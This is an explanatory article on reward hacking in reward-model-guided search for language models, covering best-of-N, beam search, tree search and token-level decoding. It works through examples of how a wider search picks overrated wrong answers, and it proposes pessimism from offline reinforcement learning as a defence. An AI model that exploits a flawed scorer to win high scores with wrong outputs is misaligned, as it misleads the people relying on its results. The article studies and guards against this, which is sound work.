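# Pessimism from offline reinforcement learning as a defence against reward hacking in language model search

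## Search guided by a reward model

A language model often gives a better answer when a program draws many attempts from it and keeps the one that a second, learned model, called a reward model, scores highest. This is known as inference-time search or test-time scaling, because the extra computing happens when the language model is used rather than when it is trained. The gains can be large. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a language model with 3 billion parameters, steered by a reward model that scores each step, was about as accurate as a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family on three sets of mathematics problems.

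The scores are only estimates, though, and searching through more candidates also turns up more that the reward model overrates. Researchers faced the same problem in offline reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from a fixed set of recorded experience. They addressed it with pessimism, which means acting on a cautious estimate wherever data are scarce. Several groups have since applied pessimism to language models. How it works depends on what the search scores and what it uses to score it.

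### Sampling a response

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats, until it draws the token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y of T tokens is therefore a product:

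π_ref(y | x) = π_ref(y₁ | x) × π_ref(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π_ref(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Here π_ref stands for the output distribution of the base model, the frozen language model that supplies the candidates.

Suppose a model is asked how many pens are left when a shop has 4 boxes of 12 pens and sells 15 pens. A good solution has two steps, 4 × 12 = 48 and 48 − 15 = 33. In this example, with invented probabilities, every solution starts with "4", and the base model then puts probability 0.6 on "×" and 0.4 on "+". It ends at 33 with probability 0.9 after "×" and 0.1 after "+", because a later step occasionally corrects the mistake of choosing "+". A single sample is therefore right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

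### Kinds of reward model

The most common reward model learns from preferences. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask people which of the two is better. They then take a language model, fit it with a small output layer that produces a single number r(x, y), and train it on the choices. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives the training rule from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers response a to response b is

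σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the pairs. If one response scores 2 points higher than another, the predicted chance that it is preferred is 88%. Adding 100 to every score would leave every predicted preference unchanged, because the predictions depend only on differences between scores. A high score therefore does not mean that a response is good in any absolute sense.

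Correctness labels can replace the judges when someone can check the answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps each. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to every training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a "verifier" to predict the label. Such a scorer is now usually called an outcome reward model. Cobbe and colleagues pointed out that some solutions reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which these labels cannot detect. For example, someone who writes 12 + 12 + 12 = 36 and then 36 − 3 = 33 makes two mistakes about the pens, but the solution is labelled "correct".

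A process reward model uses the problem and the solution so far to score each step with a number between 0 and 1. Its training labels can come from people, which is expensive, or from sampling, where a language model completes the solution several times from that step and a program counts how many completions reach the known answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two common ways of turning this count into a label. A soft label is the fraction of completions that succeed, and a hard label is 1 if any of them succeeds and 0 otherwise. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used eight completions per step in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. If each completion after the false step 4 + 12 = 16 has a 10% chance of recovering, the chance that at least one of eight recovers is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the hard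 label would mark that step as correct more often than not.

A value model estimates the chance that the solution will end correctly if the language model continues from the current step. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) contrasts this with a reward, which in the paper's sense evaluates the steps already written. For example, "Let p be the number of pens" is a correct step, but it barely changes the chance of success.

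In practice the categories overlap. Yu, Gao and Wang prove that training a scorer on outcome labels for unfinished solutions produces a value model. The scorer is trained to minimise the squared error in predicting, at every step of every sampled solution, whether that solution's final answer was right. For a given beginning, the prediction that minimises this error is the average label over all the sampled solutions that share it, which estimates the chance of success from that point.

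Step labels from sampled completions also forecast whether a solution will end correctly. Zhang and colleagues compared a process reward model trained on about 860,000 samples with these labels against one trained on about 264,000 samples with human labels. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the first wrong step in a solution, the human-labelled model averaged 56.5 out of 100 and the completion-labelled model 40.1. The completion-labelled model did slightly better at picking one of eight finished solutions, with an average accuracy of 65.9% against 64.9%. A scorer can evidently be useful for choosing answers while being rather poor at finding errors. Many process reward models used for search forecast success in this way.

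### Best-of-N

The simplest search procedure samples N complete responses independently from the base model, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. With N = 4 on the pens problem, the chance that at least one sample reaches 33 is 1 − 0.42⁴, about 97%. A scorer that always ranked right solutions above wrong ones would raise accuracy from 58% to 97% with no change to the base model. Real scorers fall short of that, but Cobbe and colleagues, choosing among 100 solutions per problem, got roughly the improvement they would have expected from a model 30 times larger.

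Best-of-N uses only the reward model to evaluate candidates. Every candidate is complete before scoring starts, so there is no need to predict how a partial one will turn out.

### Beam search over reasoning steps

Best-of-N spends as much on a solution that went wrong in its first line as on any other. Beam search drops weak beginnings early. In the version of Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, the program

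1. samples N candidate first steps;
2. scores each with a process reward model;
3. keeps the N/M highest-scoring ones;
4. samples M next steps from each survivor, which brings the number back to N, and returns to the scoring.

The loop runs until the solutions are complete or 40 rounds have passed. The reward model then helps choose among the finished answers.

Suppose that N = 4 and M = 2 in the pens example, and that two of the four first steps are 4 × 12 = 48, with a score of 0.9, and two are 4 + 12 = 16, with a score of 0.1. The program keeps the multiplications and samples two continuations of each, and at least one of the four almost certainly reaches 33. If the reward model mistakenly scores the additions higher, both survivors start from 16, and the chance that any of the four continuations recovers is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Even a perfect choice among the final answers cannot raise that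 chance. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) stress in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* that once the search has dropped the right beginning, accurate scores later on do not bring it back.

Beam search usually relies on the reward model to score unfinished responses in every round. One exception, studied by He and colleagues, ranks unfinished responses by the base model's own estimated probabilities and uses the reward model only at the end. Beam search generates no rollouts, which are continuations produced to judge the text before them. But if the reward model learned from sampled completions, its scores still reflect the ability of the model that wrote them. A step may get a low score because a weak model could not finish the response from there, even if a strong model could.

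### Tree search with rollouts

Beam search only moves forward. Monte Carlo tree search keeps a tree of partial solutions and can return to a branch that it had neglected. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, describe the cycle that the program repeats:

1. Select: walk down from the root to a leaf, favouring branches with high estimated value but leaving some room for those with few visits.
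2. Expand and evaluate: sample several possible next steps from the leaf, and estimate how promising the position is.
3. Backup: pass the estimate up to every ancestor of the leaf, updating the record of each.

The classic way to evaluate a position is a rollout, which continues from that position to the end. From 4 × 12 = 48, the program has the base model finish the solution, scores the result, and credits the score to the branch. If the rollout from 4 + 12 = 16 ends at 1 pen and scores badly, the search will mostly explore other branches in the next cycles. AlphaZero, a chess and Go program, uses a learned value model instead of rollouts. Feng and colleagues adapt its design and use a separate outcome reward model to score finished answers.

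Snell and colleagues test a simpler related method called lookahead search. It works like beam search, except that before scoring a step the program continues the solution for up to k more steps, always taking the most probable token, and uses the reward model's score at the end of that continuation. With k = 0 it is ordinary beam search. They count lookahead search as using N × (k + 1) samples, so looking ahead three steps multiplies the sample count by four.

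Rollouts add a second component that can be wrong, the rollout model. For the pens, this is the base model, and its continuations are real solutions that the program could return. Other tasks need something closer to a simulator. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), one language model both proposes the next action, such as a subquestion to answer, and predicts the resulting state. WebDreamer, a system for operating websites described in the survey *World Models* (2026), uses a language model to predict the page that would follow a click or a typed entry, and picks actions by searching over the predicted pages. The real website may respond quite differently, in which case the search can choose badly even if the reward model scores the predicted page accurately.

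### Token-level decoding

The last procedure changes the sampling itself. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, define the value V of a partial response as the reward that the finished response would earn on average if the base model wrote the rest. At each position, their method draws the next token z with probability proportional to

π_ref(z | x, y₁, …, y_t) × exp(λ V(x, y₁, …, y_t, z)).

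The program adds λV to the base model's log-probability for each token, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. The weight λ sets how strongly V changes the base model's probabilities, and λ = 0 leaves them unchanged. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the rule in this additive form for a family of methods, which differ mainly in where V comes from.

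After "4" in the pens problem, "×" has probability 0.6 and value 0.9, and "+" has probability 0.4 and value 0.1. With λ = 2, the weights become 0.6 × e^1.8 ≈ 3.63 and 0.4 × e^0.2 ≈ 0.49. This raises the probability of "×" to 88% and lowers that of "+" to 12%, so addition is less likely but still possible.

Mudgal and colleagues train the value model in one of two ways. The first fits its value at every position to the reward for the complete sampled response. The second uses the fact that the value of a partial response must equal the average value one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. They also propose a procedure between token-by-token search and best-of-N. It samples K blocks of several tokens each, keeps the block with the highest value, and continues from there. This procedure matched the reward of best-of-N with K up to ten times smaller than N.

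The method runs no rollouts during decoding, so it relies on the learned value at every token and has no finished text to check that value against. The value also predicts the expected reward if the base model completes the response, even though the steered model will write the rest.

### Proxy reward, true reward and regret

All four procedures maximise a proxy reward, which is the score that the reward model gives. The search has no access to the true reward, which is the quality that someone actually wants. In the pens example, the true reward is 1 if the answer is 33 and 0 otherwise. Reward hacking, or overoptimisation, occurs when more optimisation raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. Cobbe and colleagues saw an early case in which accuracy rose as they ranked up to 400 solutions per problem, then started to drop beyond that.

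Theorists compare methods by their regret. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines regret as the expected true reward of a comparison policy minus that of the method under study, where a policy is any rule for producing responses. Against a policy that always answers 33, a single sample from the base model has a regret of 0.42, and best-of-4 with a flawless scorer has a regret of about 0.03. Huang and colleagues measure the reward model's quality by its average squared error on responses drawn from the base model. That average can be small even if the scores for a few rare responses are far off.

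A reward model's scores tend to have the least support from training data when responses are rare. A response is out of distribution for a reward model when it is unlike the data on which that model trained, so text that is ordinary for the base model can still be out of distribution for the reward model. Snell and colleagues seem to have run into this problem. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a public set of human step labels for solutions written by GPT-4, and used it to score solutions from PaLM 2, a Google model. Even plain best-of-N exploited the reward model easily. They suspected that the cause was the mismatch between the two models' writing, and switched to labels from PaLM 2's own rollouts.

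Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or training, rather than from randomness in the outcome. Suppose a value model outputs 0.9 after the step 4 × 12 = 48. If that figure is correct, the base model will still fail one time in ten because its outputs are random. The epistemic uncertainty is about whether 0.9 is correct. A value model trained on thousands of similar solutions gives a better-supported estimate than one trained on three, but both may output the same number. More data would reduce the epistemic uncertainty but not the randomness.

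A search that uses only the scores treats those two value models alike. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, ask whether best-of-N can resist reward hacking and still get the full benefit of the extra samples, and the same question applies to the other three procedures. A search can easily avoid reward hacking by drawing one sample and ignoring the reward model, but it then gets only 58% on the pens. It is harder to discount the scores that have no good grounds while keeping most of the improvement towards 97%.

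## How search exploits small scoring errors

The more candidates there are in best-of-N, the more the winner's score tends to come from reward model error. This is ordinary selection bias, which affects anyone who picks the largest of several noisy measurements, such as an employer who hires the top scorer among a hundred applicants on a rough test and finds the new employee good, but not as good as the score suggested.

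Reward hacking is a stronger claim than selection bias because it requires the true reward to fall. Selection bias alone widens the difference between true and proxy reward as N grows, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the "proxy gap". The true reward may still keep rising as this gap widens.

### What noise alone costs

Suppose that the true reward G and the proxy reward P of a random response follow a joint normal distribution, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is ρ. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out what best-of-N achieves in this case. Any such pair satisfies

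G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is another standard normal variable, independent of P. Best-of-N looks only at the values of P. Knowing which of them is largest gives no information about Z, so the winner's Z averages 0, and

E[G of the winner] = ρ × E[max(P₁, …, P_N)].

A perfect scorer would pick the largest G. Since G and P have the same distribution, the expected maximum of G equals that of P. The imperfect scorer's expected reward is therefore exactly ρ times the perfect scorer's.

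With N = 16 samples, the highest score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If ρ = 0.5, the sample with that score has an expected true reward of 0.88. With N = 4,096, the average highest score rises to 3.63 and the expected true reward to 1.81. The overestimate and the true reward both roughly double. Under these assumptions, drawing more samples never lowers the expected true reward.

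It does become very inefficient. For large N the expected maximum is close to √(2 ln N), so an imperfect scorer matches a perfect one at N when it has N′ samples such that ρ√(2 ln N′) = √(2 ln N). This gives

N′ = N^(1/ρ²).

For ρ = 0.5 and N = 16, the formula gives 16⁴ = 65,536 samples. But it holds only in the limit and overestimates the number needed at practical sizes. Using the exact expected maxima lowers the figure to about 2,900, which is still a lot of samples to match the result of 16. In simulations with N between 4 and 16, Reddy M and Karmakar found that the number needed was 8 to 24 times smaller than the formula predicts.

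True reward can keep rising even when the reward and the error aren't normally distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers a score that is the sum of the true reward and an independent error. If the error is light-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error shrinks faster than any exponential, and the true reward has no upper limit, the expected true reward grows without bound as the search selects for higher scores. The danger comes from heavy-tailed errors, where large overestimates are common enough to dominate the top of the ranking.

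### The exploit example

For the true reward to fall, the responses at the very top of the ranking have to be worse than the ones just below them. A small invented case, the exploit example, makes this easy to calculate. For some prompt, the base model's responses are

- correct 40% of the time, with a score of 1;
- plainly wrong 59.9% of the time, with a score of 0;
- wrong but overrated 0.1% of the time, with a score of 1.1.

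Best-of-N returns a correct response if the sample contains no overrated response and at least one correct one. The chance of drawing no overrated response is 0.999^N. The chance that all N responses are plainly wrong is 0.599^N, and subtracting it leaves

accuracy = 0.999^N − 0.599^N.

| N | Accuracy | Average score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 16 | 98% | 1.00 |
| 512 | 60% | 1.04 |
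| 4,096 | 2% | 1.10 |

Accuracy peaks at N = 12, at 98.6%, and then declines towards zero. The winner's score never stops rising.

A scorer's correlation with correctness over ordinary responses is a very poor guide to its accuracy on the few that a wide search will select. This scorer does very well on the usual measures, with a correlation of 0.997 and an average squared error of about 0.001. Someone who tested it on 500 random responses would have a 61% chance of finding no error. But at N = 4,096 it does far worse than picking a response at random, while the Gaussian scorer, with a correlation of only 0.5, would still be improving.

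The exploit in the example does damage because the score can put a wrong answer strictly above every right one. If the overrated responses scored 0.9 instead of 1.1, they would win only when no correct response turned up, and accuracy would approach 100%. If they scored exactly 1 and the program broke ties at random, accuracy would level off at 0.4/0.401, or 99.8%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses this tied case for verifiers that only accept or reject. In that case, false acceptances hardly matter when there are few samples but limit accuracy when there are many.

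The problem is worse on hard prompts. If 0.1% of responses are still exploits but only 1% are correct, the search needs many samples to find a correct answer, which also makes it more likely to draw an exploit. Accuracy peaks at about 72%, near N = 239.

Real scores vary more smoothly. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring wrong one. Let the scores of correct responses follow a normal distribution with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong responses another with μ_w and σ_w. If correct responses score higher on average but wrong ones are more spread out, accuracy first rises and then falls. The top wrong score catches up with the top correct score at roughly

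n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If scores have a standard deviation of 1 for correct responses and 1.5 for wrong ones, the turning point n* is about 3,000 when the mean scores differ by 2 and about 7 when they differ by 1. So a modest change in the reward model can move n* from far beyond any realistic budget to well inside it.

This model and the earlier Gaussian one give different answers because the earlier one assumes the same spread of error everywhere, while this one assumes that wrong answers have noisier scores than right ones. Yano and colleagues tested which assumption is closer to the truth by running six leading reward models on 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct responses had a higher mean score, and wrong responses often had a larger variance, though one reward model was largely an exception. On some sets of mathematics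 problems, accuracy rose and then fell.

### Declines in practice

The classic measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers wanted to plot true reward against the amount of optimisation, but human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then ran best-of-N against each proxy and scored the winning responses with the gold model.

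They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of winners has moved from the base model's own output. For best-of-N it equals ln N − (N − 1)/N. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

with α and β depending on the proxy. The curve climbs at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and then drops. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict an experiment that reached N = 60,000. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β and so declined later. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to learn from, none of the proxies did much better than chance.

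Gao and colleagues also noted that normally distributed noise would make the gold reward rise steadily, as in the calculation above, so noise could explain a shallower climb but not why the reward eventually falls. They expected that most of the fall came from responses unlike the proxy's training data, where a pattern the proxy had learned no longer holds. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. This is an interpretation of the curve, which they did not confirm by inspecting the winning responses. Their gold standard was itself a reward model, so the experiment leaves out any error that the labels would share with human judges.

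Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and asked how much preference data buys. The highest gold reward that best-of-N reached, at the best N for each proxy, grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. That is slow. If the peak were strictly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. (For the smallest proxy, plain ln M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slowness.)

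These two experiments use a model's judgments as the ground truth. On GSM8K, where an answer is either right or wrong, Yu, Wu and Block also saw accuracy under standard best-of-N rise and then fall as N grew. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that control robots, where a wider search more often picks a candidate whose score is too high.

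True quality does not always fall at the search budgets people use. Reddy M and Karmakar tested scorers on short computer programs, whose true quality they could measure by running them. In a tiny language with six operations, a crude learned scorer did best near N = 512. By N = 2,048, the programs it picked matched only 10% of the test cases, compared with 83% for programs selected by running them. In a richer language with about 10 billion possible programs, the same kind of scorer levelled off without a significant decline, and a stronger one kept improving up to N = 4,096. It is unknown whether the stronger scorer would eventually get worse with a larger N. In the exploit example, too, someone who stopped at N = 12 would see only improvement.

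Their experiments with language models as judges show roughly how common exploits are. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 32 programs for each problem, with no instruction to deceive, and then judged them without running them. On 13% of the problems where the samples varied in quality, at least one program scored 0.8 or more with the judge and 0.2 or less on the real tests. That is far more frequent than one response in a thousand, although such a program does damage only if the judge also scores it above the good ones.

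### Two sources of error in a step score

Step scores learned from sampled completions reflect the ability of the model that wrote them, and the search may use a different one. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the resulting error from the reward model's other mistakes. Let r be the score of a partial solution, π₁ the language model whose completions supplied the training labels, and π₂ the language model that the search actually uses. Write q(π) for the true chance that π finishes the solution correctly. Then

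r − q(π₂) = [r − q(π₁)] + [q(π₁) − q(π₂)].

The first bracket is the reward model's own error in predicting the model it learned from. The second is the error from assuming the wrong continuation policy. The identity holds because q(π₁) cancels, and separating the two errors matters because they need different remedies.

In the pens problem from the previous section, the base model recovers from the false step 4 + 12 = 16 with probability 0.1. Suppose a stronger model, which recovers with probability 0.6, wrote the reward model's training completions, and the reward model scores the step 0.65. The total error is 0.55, of which 0.05 is the reward model's error in predicting the stronger model's recovery rate and 0.50 is the difference between the two models' recovery rates. More labels from the stronger model could remove the 0.05 but not the 0.50.

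An error that raised every score by the same amount would not change which candidate wins. This error is uneven because a stronger model helps most after a mistake. Suppose the strong model succeeds with probability 0.98 after the correct step, 4 × 12 = 48, and 0.60 after a false one, while the base model succeeds with prob 0.9 and 0.1. The gap between the two steps is then 0.8 for the base model but only 0.38 in the labels, which come from the strong model. The labels still rank the steps correctly, but a much smaller error in the reward model is enough to reverse the order.

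Qiao and colleagues looked for both parts of the scoring error in models that solve mathematics problems with pictures. They trained a process reward model and first tested it on solutions by the same language model that had supplied the labels. On familiar kinds of problems its errors averaged about zero, with some spread, but they were substantially larger on a geometry set held out of training. They then had a weaker model with 2 billion parameters complete each partial solution 16 times. Measured against those results, the scores were too high on average, and more so on unfamiliar problems. This second test measures the total error, so the overestimate on unfamiliar problems probably combines both parts. On familiar problems it more likely comes from the switch of models, because the reward model's own errors had averaged about zero on a similar set. "Uncertainty in step-by-step search"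 covers remedies, and "Errors in the rollout model" covers the related problem of continuations that are themselves wrong.

### Search that falls behind plain sampling

Errors in step scores can also make beam search permanently discard a correct partial solution. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions and discards none. It tested two language models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 harder competition problems. Either a value model or a process reward model guided the search. The sample size, or number of finished solutions, ranged from 1 to 32.

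With one solution, search clearly outperformed repeated sampling. On GSM8K, search with the process reward model led by over 20 percentage points, but repeated sampling had overtaken it by 16 solutions and was about 5 points ahead at 32. On MATH, search with the value model lost its lead at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. The gap was wider on harder problems. For DeepSeekMath on the hardest level of MATH, value-guided search went from 7 points ahead to 24 points behind, and it ended 33 points behind when the training data left out that level.

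These figures measure coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. Coverage favours repeated sampling, which would still need a way to find the correct solution among the 32. It suits settings such as theorem proving, where a program can check every candidate, better than those where a user wants a single answer. Comparing equal sample sizes, however, favours search, because it generated eight candidate steps for each one it kept.

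Yu, Li and Wang traced the problem to pruning. They completed partial solutions several times each to find out which were viable, meaning they could still lead to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed value-guided searches, depending on the model and benchmark, the search had viable partial solutions among its candidates at some step and dropped them all. The scores were doing harm at those steps, since choosing at random with a slight tilt towards high scores did better. At the most random setting they tried, all candidates had nearly the same chance of surviving (if scores lie between 0 and 1, the best is at most 11% likelier to survive than the worst), yet the chance of keeping a viable partial solution rose by 6 percentage points on MATH and 11 on the levels left out of training.

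Coverage generally kept rising with sample size, though more slowly than under repeated sampling, so this isn't quite reward hacking as defined above. A second experiment comes closer. It held the number of surviving solutions at eight and increased the number of candidates competing for those places. The extra candidates didn't improve coverage, and in some settings it fell. Raising N in best-of-N also increases competition for the same places, and more competition gives overrated beginnings more chances to displace viable ones.

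### A decline that a better search removed

When accuracy falls as the search budget grows, the scorer is not necessarily the cause. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*. They ran an AlphaZero-style tree search, with Llama 2 7B as the language model and a learned value model, on GSM8K and on Game24, a puzzle where the player must make 24 from four numbers. Raising the budget from medium to large lowered accuracy from 56.7% to 53.6% on GSM8K and from 84.3% to 82.9% on Game24.

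ReSCALE changes only the search and keeps the same language model and value model. To choose the next step, the standard method keeps returning to branches that look good and finally favours the one with the most visits. ReSCALE instead uses Sequential Halving, which gives every candidate the same number of simulations, drops the worse half and repeats. With 8 candidates and 24 simulations, every candidate gets one simulation, the best four get two more each, and the best two get four more each. ReSCALE also adds random noise when it picks the initial candidates. At the large budget it reached 58.4% on GSM8K and 85.3% on Game24, both higher than at the medium budget.

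In a separate test on GSM8K, removing Sequential Halving lowered performance by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7. Ugadiarov and colleagues also examined search trees that had led to wrong answers. The standard method had concentrated most of its visits on a few branches and neglected alternatives that might have been better, and larger budgets made the imbalance worse.

So scorer errors alone don't explain some of the declines. The value model was equally inaccurate in both versions of the search, and only one version got worse. The model's errors may still have contributed, because with perfect estimates the favourite branch would usually have been right, and concentrating visits on it would have done little harm. Most likely, an early overestimate attracted visits to one branch, and the standard method never visited the others enough to correct it. Ugadiarov and colleagues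 did not run the standard search with perfect values, which would have shown how much the value errors and the search method each contributed. The Game24 decline is also small, at 1.4 points, when results varied by about a point between configurations.

The scores of the returned answers would help distinguish the two kinds of failure. In reward hacking, the search finds an answer with a high but misleading score. A search that neglects good branches may return an answer that scores lower than one it could have found. Ugadiarov and colleagues report accuracy and token counts but not these scores, so it is unclear how much of the standard search's failure came from exploiting its value model and how much from searching badly. A more cautious scorer would help with the exploitation, but it might not help a search that barely looks at the alternatives.

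## Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning starts from a fixed record of what an earlier controller did, such as driving logs or a robot's past movements, and the learner cannot try anything new. Each entry records a state s, the action a the controller took, the reward r it received, and the next state s′. The learner has to use these entries to produce a policy that earns as much reward as possible in the real environment.

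A common approach is to learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterwards. The learner goes through the record and repeatedly moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)),

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At the same time, the policy shifts towards the actions with the highest Q.

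The second term causes the trouble because the record may not include the action that the policy prefers at s′, which leaves no data to correct that action's estimate. Suppose that s′ offers ten actions, each with a true value of 0.5, and that the record covers only one of them. If the other nine estimates are random numbers between 0 and 1, the highest of them averages 0.9. The policy picks that action, and the inflated value enters the target for s and then the targets for the states before s. A learner that could act would try the action and correct its estimate, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, but an offline learner cannot.

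Best-of-N has the same selection effect, but offline learning makes it worse by using the selected estimates to train others.

### Why a lower bound helps

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain the problem with a single decision that has no later states. Let μ(a) be the true average reward of action a, and μ̂(a) its average over the N(a) times it appears in the record. If a* is the best action and â the one with the highest recorded average, then

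μ(a*) − μ(â) ≤ [μ̂(â) − μ(â)] + [μ(a*) − μ̂(a*)].

The left side is the regret. The second bracket averages zero because the truly best action doesn't depend on random variation in the data. The first bracket tends to be positive because the learner chose â for its high estimate. Jin and colleagues call the first bracket "spurious correlation" and the second "intrinsic uncertainty".

Suppose one action has an expected reward of 1 and appears 100 times in the data, while 1,000 others have an expected reward of 0 and appear once each. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the good action's average is accurate to about 0.1. The highest reward observed among the other 1,000 will be 3.2 on average, so a learner that picks the action with the highest observed average will almost certainly pick a worthless one.

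Pessimism replaces each estimate with a lower bound. The argument that this works has three steps.

1. Assume a margin Γ(a) such that |μ̂(a) − μ(a)| ≤ Γ(a) for all actions at once. (Jin and colleagues require this to hold with high probability over the possible records.)
2. Choose the action ã with the highest lower bound, μ̂(a) − Γ(a).
3. It follows that μ(ã) ≥ μ̂(ã) − Γ(ã) ≥ μ̂(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ μ(a*) − 2Γ(a*).

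The middle inequality in step 3 holds because ã has the highest lower bound, and the other two follow from the assumption. The regret is therefore at most 2Γ(a*), which depends only on how well the record covers the good action. Uncertainty about a bad action doesn't loosen this bound, because it only moves that action further down the ranking.

In the example, a margin of 4.1/√N(a) covers all 1,001 actions simultaneously with a probability of at least 95%. Subtracting it lowers the good action's estimate to about 0.6 and the highest estimate among the worthless actions to about −0.9, so the learner chooses correctly. But if the good action had also appeared only once, every action would have the same margin, and subtracting it would not change the ranking. Regret would be guaranteed only to be at most 8.2, which is useless when the largest possible regret is 1. A penalty can help only if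 it is larger for the overrated options than for the good ones.

With several decisions in a row, the method works backwards from the last step and subtracts a margin at each one before it calculates the values of earlier steps. The guarantee becomes

regret ≤ 2 E[Γ₁(s₁, a₁) + … + Γ_H(s_H, a_H)],

where H is the number of steps and the states and actions are those that the best policy would visit in the real environment. The record does not have to cover everything, only that policy's path.

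Jin and colleagues give an explicit margin for environments in which rewards and transitions are linear in a known list of features φ(s, a):

Γ(s, a) = β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), with Λ = I + the sum of φφᵀ over the record.

The penalty is small when the record contains many entries with similar features. If every action has its own feature, the penalty reduces to β/√(N(a) + 1), much like the margin in the example. Online learners often add the same quantity to their estimates to encourage exploration, whereas pessimism subtracts it. When the record covers the best policy's path well, the regret shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Jin and colleagues also prove that, in this linear setting, no offline method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Pessimism removes the damage from misleading estimates, but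 it cannot make up for missing information about the good actions.

### Penalties and halts in a learned simulator

Model-based methods use the record to train a dynamics model, which predicts the next state, and then let the policy practise inside it. A policy that practises for long enough tends to find places where the simulator wrongly predicts high rewards. MOPO, from Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, discourages this by training the policy on a reduced reward:

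r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a).

Here u(s, a) is an upper bound on the distance between the predicted distribution over next states and the real one. The proof uses an exact identity. A policy's return in the simulator differs from its real return by γ times a sum, over all the simulated steps, of the difference in expected future reward between the predicted next state and the real one. If rewards never exceed r_max in size, each of these differences is at most u(s, a) × r_max/(1 − γ). Setting λ = γ r_max/(1 − γ) therefore makes the penalised return a lower bound on the real one, for every policy at once. The policy that maximises it satisfies

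true return of MOPO's policy ≥ true return of π − 2λ × (total u along π's simulated path)

for any comparison policy π. The factor of 2 arises for the same reason as in the single decision.

Taken literally, the theory is extremely cautious. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, λ is 99, so a distance of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from the reward, almost the maximum for one step. Nobody can calculate the true distance without the real dynamics, so in practice Yu and colleagues train several dynamics models, each predicting a next state and a standard deviation, and use the largest of these standard deviations as u. They acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees" and treat λ as a setting to tune. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same general form, r − λu, but describes u as usually being the disagreement among the models. Disagreement is closer to epistemic uncertainty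 than the largest standard deviation is, because a model can correctly predict a large standard deviation for a random outcome.

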